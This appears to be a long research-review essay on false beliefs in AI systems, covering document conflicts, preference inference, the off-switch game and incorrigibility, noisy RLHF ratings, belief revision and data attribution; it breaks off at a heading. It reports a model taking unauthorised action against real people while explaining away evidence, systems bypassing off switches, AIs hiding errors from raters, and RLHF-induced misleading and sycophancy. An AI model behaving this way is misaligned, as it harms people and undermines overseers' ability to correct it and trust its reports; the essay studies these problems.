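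Language models can notice that documents contradict each other and still be swayed by repetition. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models pointed out contradictions between documents more than 89.8 per cent of the time. Further documents that only repeated one side still changed some of their answers, though less often than when the models had started with no documents.

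Training a model to miss fewer corrections can make it accept more falsehoods. Suppose 100 documents contradict a model's beliefs, and the document is right in 50 cases and the model in the other 50. If the model follows 70 per cent of the documents regardless of which are right, it gets 35 correct answers by following true documents and 15 by rejecting false ones, or 50 in all. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent, it gets 45 and 5, which is still 50. To get more than 50 right, it has to follow true documents more often than false ones.

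*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a document was least likely to persuade a model about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Caution makes sense for disputed facts, but for changing ones, a recent document is probably more reliable than the model's memory.

Jang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B. When they cut its reasoning short, its score on altered competition problems rose from 33 to 54 per cent, but its score on the original problems fell from 75 to 31. Much of that loss may have come from the difficulty of the originals, which need long reasoning, so it may overstate the trade-off between the two scores. They also tried hints that told the model to take the question as written, and one of these raised the score on the altered problems to 45 per cent without lowering the score on the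 originals. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this is only modest evidence that a remedy can avoid the trade-off.

Researchers have also not found a simple switch inside models that controls whether they rely on the context or on memory. Some *attention heads*, parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another, push the output towards the context, and others push it towards memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes experiments in which heads changed roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore work on one document but not on another.

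### When the belief is the false one

In most of these experiments, the model's belief was true and the text was false, so a model that kept its belief was right about the world even if it misread the text. The robot's case was different, because its belief was false and the chronicle was correct.

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it dismissed them as fabricated. A Google search eventually corrected the error. The false belief probably arose because a model's training text ends at some date, and its parameters don't change as time passes.

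In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model concluded that it must treat the text "as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The model had rejected the evidence in Karpathy's articles, but it accepted the newsletter and misread it as fiction, which is almost exactly the robot's error. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens.

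Such a misreading can also serve a goal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised action against real people during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The model often stated that these people were simulated, and it treated ambiguous evidence as confirmation. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that a software project's owner was an AI, although human programmers also use such assistants.

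When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added clear evidence that the people were real, the model usually acknowledged this if asked directly, but continued the action anyway. Although the model's original behavior looks like evidence interpreted to fit a false belief, Järviniemi and colleagues regard the findings as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

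*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out that in the usual experiments, researchers estimate how strongly a model holds a belief rather than setting that strength themselves. Deliberately implanting a false belief would make it easier to establish what causes a misreading.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to teach 25 copies of a small model one false fact each. They also trained a single model to believe any fact that appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They then challenged the false facts by asking questions that assumed the truth and by telling the models that authoritative sources contradicted these facts. The SDF models kept to their false facts more often than the tag-trained model did. In one published answer, the tag-trained model dismissed the true account as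 outdated and invented an authority to support the false one.

A model that calls a true account outdated is explaining it away. But Sutradhar and Roger only told the models that contrary sources existed, without showing them any. They also scored whether a model still asserted the false fact at the end, but did not record how it interpreted the sources.

Slocum and colleagues used staged web searches to show models text that contradicted their implanted false beliefs, and the beliefs weakened. But they measured only whether each belief survived, so their results again don't show how the models interpreted the text. They also found that these models rated synthetic documents about the implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. The new belief may have made the documents seem more credible, or the models may have got used to the documents' style. Wang and colleagues showed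 a model both laws of gravity, a kind of test that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) calls "Context Comparison". That model had to choose between two texts, whereas the robot misunderstood a single text.

No published study appears to have implanted a false belief in a model, shown it a document that plainly contradicts the belief, and scored how it interprets the document. Researchers could do this with the chronicle. They would train one copy of a model on documents that assume saints cannot die, and another on unrelated documents. Then they would give both copies the same page and ask what happened to the man in 1170 and what "died" means there. If the first copy answered that he entered a monastery and the second that his life ended, the implanted belief would probably explain the difference. The researchers could repeat the test with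 increasingly explicit pages, adding a cause of death, a burial and a tomb, to find out how explicit a text must be before the model stops reinterpreting it.

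## What happens when the false belief is about what people want?

Some systems try to work out what a person wants so that they can help. They can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from the person's choices, corrections and ratings. This requires an assumption about how behaviour reflects preference. If that assumption is false, the system will misread the behaviour, much as the robot misread the chronicle.

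Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse kind starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random:

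probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value ÷ β)

A larger β means more random choices. If β is 1, people choose an option about 2.7 times as often as one worth 1 less.

### A snack taken in haste

Suppose there are crisps on a person's desk and apples in the kitchen. Over several weeks, the person takes crisps 80 per cent of the time. A system that assumes deliberate choice, with β at 1, calculates ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39, concludes that crisps are worth 1.39 more to this person than apples, and orders more crisps.

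In fact, the person is in a hurry three times out of four and grabs whatever is nearest, which is the crisps. With time to choose, they take an apple four times out of five. They therefore take crisps in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 of cases, as the system observed. By the system's formula, their unhurried choices show a preference for apples of 1.39, so the system has inferred a preference of the right strength, but for crisps instead of apples. Observing another thousand snacks would make it more certain of this mistake, as usually happens when a learner's hypotheses leave out the truth.

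Swapping the snacks would help, because the person would take the apples from the desk 95 per cent of the time, while the system would have predicted 20 per cent. If the system can also consider distance, it can fit both sets of observations by concluding that apples are worth 0.78 more than crisps and that walking to the kitchen lowers a snack's value by 2.17. It now correctly believes that the person prefers apples, but it also believes that the person strongly dislikes the walk. Whether that second belief is false depends on whether we regard the person's haste as a mistake or as a reasonable wish to save time, and we can't determine that from the snack counts.

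*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a similar case, in which a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The paper's model allowed for people who plan to go to the café but give in to temptation when they pass the doughnuts, and it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. That is only slightly better than even, which seems right after three meals. A model that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat one of the three trips as random. Evans and colleagues also split 120 people into two groups and showed each a different walk. The group that saw a walk ending at the doughnut shop, after two earlier trips to the café, rated temptation as the best explanation.

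*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is rational can lead a system to worse conclusions than learning nothing from their behaviour, but that a system with a correct model of the person's bias can learn more than it would from rational behaviour. A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits, and a robot concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot updates towards the opposite of what the person wants.

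No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how accurate the assumption has to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small bias, if chosen maliciously, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by contrast, found that many common models can't guarantee accurate inferences even when they are only slightly wrong. The results are compatible, since a method with no guarantee in the worst case may still work well on the mistakes people usually make.

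Some doubt remains even if the person never errs. Suppose one guest eats only apples, and another likes apples and pears equally and takes an apple half the time. If an unknown guest is equally likely to be either one, seeing them take an apple raises the probability that they are the first guest to 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the probability has a ceiling like this whenever all the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another.

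### Can behaviour separate preferences from errors?

The behaviour in the snack example had two explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that there are always many more explanations, and that preferring simple ones doesn't identify the right one.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behaviour, or policy, π:

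p(R) = π

To rule out ignorance as an excuse, they suppose that the system already knows π completely and can predict everything the person will do. It still can't recover R. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward and always does π. These are some of the possibilities for the person with the snacks:

| What the person wants | How they turn wants into behaviour |
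|---|---|
| Apples | Chooses well with time to think, grabs the nearest snack in a hurry |
| Exactly what they do | Always gets what they want |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed pattern regardless |
| The opposite of what they do | Always fails |
| To avoid apples | As in the first row, but treating every want as an aversion and every aversion as a want |

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows of the table can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so their complexity is close to the minimum.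 The pair in the last row is about as complex as the one in the first, because it only reverses two signs.

A system that picked the wrong row could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. They conclude that the system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is alone.

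The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. They note that a full account of someone's biases would contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But predicting the behaviour may require all that detail anyway. If wants and biases really produce what people do, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain them.

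A related objection is that the same argument would count against physics. A "law" that merely lists every event would also describe the history of the universe, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. The comparison holds for prediction, but a system meant to help people also has to know which parts of the program are wants it should satisfy and which are errors it should work around. The brain may contain no such division. Preferring simple explanations also does little to rule out the last row of the table, since a language for describing people could express aversions as briefly as wants.

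Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and tried adding modest assumptions. Their example is a student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work, but a system that expects only random errors can't tell this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

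In a 2019 experiment, a neural network learned a person's way of planning from simulated behaviour. The experiment assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the person's biases sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner worsened the results by much more than this improved them. The experiment shows that extra assumptions can make the problem solvable in principle. The results were disappointing partly because of the limits of neural networks at the time.

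People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, treats attributing preferences to someone as a stance we take in order to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict what the person will do. That would explain why predicting someone's behavior perfectly isn't enough to determine what they want.

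### Why uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction

A system that may be wrong about what someone wants should let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a system would have its own reason to do so. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

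Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the person, a bad one is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. The value of each choice depends on how likely the robot thinks it is that the plan is bad:

| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

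If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person stops only bad plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Being switched off is then useful information about what the person wants.

If the person sometimes errs, the robot has to weigh the bad plans they would stop against the good plans they would stop by mistake. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the robot thinks the plan has at least a 5.3 per cent chance of being bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. Sometimes we want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

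Later work reached similar conclusions in more general versions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

The table uses the robot's own probabilities, which can be wrong. If a false belief has lowered the robot's estimate of the probability that its plan is bad from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the robot will bypass the person in the cases where it most needs correcting.

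*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which this kind of error makes the off switch ineffective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine work towards the person's goals, but only the person knows them. In one game, an unknown number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, describes what the person wants. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

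The faulty system estimates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it always takes that action. Five per cent of the time, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system's formula implies that no sensible person would order it to stop. The system assumes that people choose the best option at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random, so it can only interpret the order as a random mistake, which gives it no reason to obey. It dismisses the correction for the same reason that the robot distrusted the chronicle.

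If programmers instead force the system to obey the stop order, the person can achieve an average result of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then stopping any system that disobeys. But a faulty system will bypass the switch if it can find a way. Rewarding the system for being stopped, to make up for what it expects to lose, works if avoiding the switch has some downside for the system, but the system will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a slight gain.

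Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems as the sign error. The games show that the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* offers the least protection when something has gone wrong in the design, which is when people would most want an off switch. They don't refute the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, and they don't show how often real systems would make such mistakes. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

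### When the system leaves out something people care about

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a less dramatic error. A person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much the person cares about various features of the outcome. It then does what is best according to that estimate, which may not be what the person ordered.

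If a person makes mistakes, the best robot that learns what the person wants does better on average than one that always obeys, provided its model is accurate. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. But if its model leaves out features that matter to the person, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys.

Suppose a robot buys snacks for a person and considers only price and taste. One snack is cheap and delicious, another is average on both, and a third is expensive and bland. The person orders the average one because it is the only one without nuts. If the robot adds up weighted scores for price and taste, no weights, even ones that favor high prices, make the average snack the single best choice. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and buys another snack. A robot that also considered nuts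 could have explained the order.

Extra features that the person doesn't care about do much less harm. They made the simulated robots more obedient at first, but those robots eventually did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that it is missing a feature. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain the orders, will follow a person's first order whenever some weights would make that order best. With a complete set of features, it should therefore follow nearly every first order. In the test, the robot obeys ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had that order come first. If it would have refused too many, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying from then on.

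In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The same kind of estimate also tolerates a wrong value of β. If the snack system had assumed twice as much randomness, it would have doubled its estimate of how much the person preferred crisps but made the same choice. This protects against misjudging the amount of random error, but not against systematic errors such as those caused by haste.

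Carey describes an error that the test would miss. A robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and it always performs the bad one when it means to do either. The person keeps ordering the good action. The robot correctly predicts every order as it understands it, so it passes the test and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

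### Mistaken and biased ratings

Developers of language models face the same problem on a large scale. They often collect ratings in which a person compares two answers, and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the assumption of noisy rationality again:

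P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Random mistakes in the ratings bring the scores closer together but usually leave them in the right order. If 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B and a quarter of all ratings are reversed at random, 70 per cent of the recorded ratings still favour A. The difference between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The preference for A disappears only when half the ratings are reversed, and if more than half are, B scores higher.

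Biased mistakes change the order in which the reward model ranks answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases caused by raters' state while they work. In its example, a bias raises the probability that a rater prefers one of two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53. The reward model then learns a score difference of ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12, and more ratings with the same bias will only confirm it.

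Further training can greatly magnify such a small difference. In the standard form of RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, and ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score difference ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.05, a score difference of 0.12 turns even odds into 11 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If raters on average favour agreement, the reward model learns to reward it, and optimisation can then make the language model agree more than before.

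Estimates of how many ratings are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 1.4 per cent for the data set PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 for HelpSteer, 39 for HH-RLHF and 48 for SHP. For HH-RLHF, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites earlier findings of more than 25 per cent. These figures are uncertain because nobody has a list of the correct preferences. Two careful people may disagree about whether a practical answer is better than a sympathetic one, and *CleanRM* (2026) notes that ratings vary much more on questions like this than on whether an answer followed a clear instruction.

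Researchers can measure errors more directly when they know the intended reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human ratings with the programmed reward in two data sets for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The ratings contradicted the reward in 60 and 55 per cent of cases, so they agreed with it less often than random guesses would. The raters may have been judging something sensible that the programmed reward ignored, but a system trained on their ratings would still not learn the intended task.

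Raters also make mistakes because they can't see or check everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simplified case in which an AI runs commands on a computer and the rater sees only a log. If the AI hides error messages, the rater may think it succeeded and rate it too highly. If the rater is too suspicious, the AI may learn to fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work. In the first case, the rater wants the task done and wrongly believes that it was. A system that assumes the rater saw everything interprets the high rating as approval of what really happened, and so forms a false belief about what the rater wants.

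Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such errors more common (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The models date from 2024 and the raters had little time, but newer models produce work that is harder to check, so the problem may not have shrunk.

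### Where the comparison with the saint breaks down

A person's preference may not be as definite a fact as whether the saint died in 1170, which someone could check by opening the tomb. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values. If someone says they prefer apples when asked in the morning and crisps when asked at night, a system can record both answers correctly without being able to determine which snack to buy.

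Unlike the robot, the snack system can check its belief by asking the person. Most of us would accept the answer "I only took the crisps because I was late." The system can learn from that answer only if its model allows for haste and it treats the person's explanation as evidence. Otherwise it will explain the answer away, as it does the person's other behaviour.

The snack system can also change what it is trying to learn, whereas the robot's beliefs about the saint cannot affect when he died. By keeping crisps on the desk, the snack system causes more of the behaviour that misled it, and may in time create a real liking for crisps.

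Compared with a false belief about history, a false belief about what people want also behaves more like a wrong goal. The snack system aims to give the person what they want, so if it learns that the person was in a hurry, it will switch to apples without changing its aim. A language model trained on biased ratings may have no such aim. The reward model contained the mistaken estimate of what people want, and training turned that estimate into the language model's habits of answering. Telling the language model that its raters were too fond of agreement may affect its answers in that conversation, but its parameters will still favour agreement in the next one.

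## How can a false belief be found and removed?

Correcting a system permanently means changing the false belief it has stored and any conclusions it drew from that belief. This is much easier if the system has recorded its reasons.

### Programs that record their reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for a reasoning program's beliefs. Whenever the reasoning program draws a conclusion, the system stores a justification, which lists the beliefs the conclusion directly depends on. A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds. Otherwise it is "out", and the reasoning program can't use it. A justification can also require another belief to be out, which lets the reasoning program assume something by default.

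Suppose the robot had kept such a record, and someone now withdraws the visitor's claim that saints cannot die:

| Belief | Justification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saints cannot die | The visitor said so | In | Out |
| This man never died | Saints cannot die, and he was a saint | In | Out |
| He entered a monastery in 1170 | The chronicle says he "died", and he never died | In | Out |
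| He was about a hundred in 1220 | He was about fifty in 1170, and he never died | In | Out |
| His life ended in 1170 | The chronicle says he "died", and "he never died" is out | Out | In |
| He was alive in 1169 | He never died; or, the chronicle describes a sermon he gave that year | In | In |

The system follows the links from the withdrawn claim, so nobody has to remember that the belief about the monastery depended on it. The belief about 1169 remains because the sermon also supports it. The robot returns by default to the correct reading of the chronicle, which it can do only because it stored the chronicle's original word as well as its own interpretation of it.

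A truth maintenance system also prevents a belief from supporting itself through a chain of other beliefs. If the robot had used its misreading of the chronicle as evidence that saints cannot die, the record would have shown that the misreading depended on that claim.

Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for such systems, since they keep track of reasons and cannot check truth. Until someone withdraws the visitor's claim, the system maintains the false conclusions in the same way as the true ones. A contradiction can also lead the system to revise its beliefs. If the robot opens the tomb and finds the man's bones, it will believe both that he died and that he never did. It can trace the justifications back to the assumptions responsible: that the visitor was right, that the man was a saint, and that the bones are his. It then has to choose which of them to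 give up.

### Which belief should go?

Gärdenfors (1992) illustrates this choice in *Belief Revision* with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, a bird caught in a trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black. As with the robot's premises, logic alone can't show which statement is false.

With Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, who had earlier studied changes in legal codes, Gärdenfors published a general theory of such changes in 1985, now known as AGM after their initials. In this theory, *expansion* adds a belief, and *contraction* removes one, together with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a belief that may conflict with existing ones and keeps the result consistent. One can build it from the other two operations:

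K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here K is everything the robot believes and p is "this man died". The robot first contracts by "this man never died" and then adds p. To contract, it considers the largest sets of its beliefs that don't imply that he never died. One of these keeps "saints cannot die" and gives up "this man was a saint", while another does the opposite. The robot selects the best of these sets and keeps only the beliefs they share. If it can't decide between these two sets, it gives up both beliefs.

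Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), laws of nature should generally outrank single facts because they explain more. This is good advice if most of a system's general beliefs are true, but it would make the robot's error worse. The visitor's claim that saints cannot die has the form of a law, while "this man was a saint" is a single fact, so the robot would keep the claim and conclude that the man in the tomb was never a saint.

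Even if the robot chooses the right belief to give up, it may keep too much of it. Gärdenfors points out that "all European swans are white" implies "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white", and that someone has to decide whether to keep the weaker statement. The robot could similarly keep "no saint except this one can die". That is consistent with the bones, and a rule of losing as little information as possible would favour it, but the robot would still be wrong about every other saint.

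AGM also includes a disputed principle called *recovery*, under which removing a belief and then adding it back should restore every belief that was lost with it. In one of the encyclopedia's counterexamples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

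Other versions of the theory avoid this by using a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs that someone holds independently of others. Beliefs derived from the base disappear when they lose their support. Two people can then believe the same things but respond differently to a correction. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives his belief about Ms Smith from the belief that the party will support the subsidy and the belief that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. Asking them in advance what the party and Ms Smith would do could not have revealed this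 difference.

Gärdenfors describes a broader disagreement about whether to keep track of the justifications for beliefs. The foundations theory requires us to give up any belief that has lost its justification, while the coherence theory lets us keep a belief as long as it fits the others, wherever it came from. A robot that followed the coherence theory could accept that saints die and still believe that this man entered a monastery in 1170, if it could reconcile this with the bones. The foundations theory seems clearly better for removing the effects of a false belief, but it depends on records of justifications, which a neural network doesn't keep.

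### Tracing an answer to its training data

Every text in training changes the same parameters, and later texts change them again. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call it "a fundamental open problem" to find out which training data most influenced an output. Researchers would like to know whether a model trained without a certain document would still give the same answer. Retraining a large model for every document would cost far too much, so they estimate the result:

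influence of document on answer ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, which describes how changing the parameters would affect the probability of a text. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such estimates on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning the same value. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents stating these facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent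 of them, and the score of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

This is a serious weakness for tracing false beliefs, because a model learns a claim best from many texts that state it in different words. Yu and colleagues found that part of the problem comes from the usual training loss, which scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. As a model learns a claim better, the key words in the documents that taught it therefore get less weight. Suppose a model that has learned the false baking temperature gives "450" a probability of 0.99 and gives an unimportant word in the same document a probability of 0.5. The scaling factors are 0.01 and 0.5, so the unimportant word gets 50 times the weight.

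Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added misleading documents, the share rose from 1 to 100 per cent. Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times on another benchmark, which checks the estimates by retraining. However, a small model fine-tuned on invented facts is a much easier case than a model trained on a full training set.

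*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied attribution to the pretraining of a model with 8 billion parameters, but ordinary keyword search was still better at finding documents that state a fact. Those documents may have had little effect on the model's answer, though, and others can influence it without stating the fact. The influential documents matter more for removing a belief. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the necessary calculation with H was intractable at its scale. Its method instead looks for training passages whose internal representations resemble those of the output. This can find related text but can't show what caused the answer.

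Finding a single source is hard even when researchers have planted it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys that covered the same topics but lacked the crucial facts. Their method had an average recall of 52.2 per cent within its ten highest-ranked documents, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best search method they tried.

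*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closest to removing a false belief. The study consistently altered facts in the training data, so that shared words no longer reliably identified the source. Attribution methods then did better than keyword search. Removing the examples that these methods had picked out and retraining the model substantially changed its factual predictions.

Tests of the model's answers about a fact don't show whether its conclusions based on that fact changed too. Retraining without the false claim should also remove the conclusions drawn from it, if the search finds every document that depends on the claim. An article about bakery budgets may assume that ovens wear out in eight years, a figure based on the false temperature, without mentioning 450 °F. A search for the source of that temperature could easily miss the article.

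### Models that cite what they learned

Developers could train a model to cite the documents it learned from, instead of reconstructing its sources afterwards. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about fictitious people a short identifier and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on both. They then trained it to cite identifiers when answering questions about half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. When its answer was right, it cited the right document first 47.3 per cent of the time.

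That result required adding the identifier after every sentence, which increased the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model seemed to associate it with the whole text instead of the individual facts. It could still cite reasonably well if it first wrote out the rest of the document. Each fact also appeared in only one original document, unlike most widespread falsehoods.

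In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each passage hardly worked. In answers based on scientific papers, only 2.4 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct. The researchers then generated extra training text, which included questions about what a named document says on a subject and passages that combined facts from several documents and cited each one. This raised the figure to 32.6 per cent. Across all four tests, between 24 and 33 per cent of citations were correct, but the method required generating about seven times as much text as the original documents contained.

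Simply repeating the documents made the model better at recognising a document from its full text, from 27 to 75 per cent, but slightly worse at citing the source of its own answers. Larger models trained with the new method cited more accurately. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93 per cent for correctness on the scientific questions, but none of its citations were right.

A correct citation would let a reader see that the claim about saints came from one visitor. The credibility scores in ABS1 relied on the same kind of record. But neither study removed a false claim, so neither shows whether a model would stop believing something, or drop its consequences, once the source was discredited. A model's citation is also a learned association, and the document it names may support an answer that the model learned elsewhere. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building models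 in which the calculation behind each prediction can be traced to particular training texts, which would tie the source more closely to the answer.

### Filtering, correcting and unlearning

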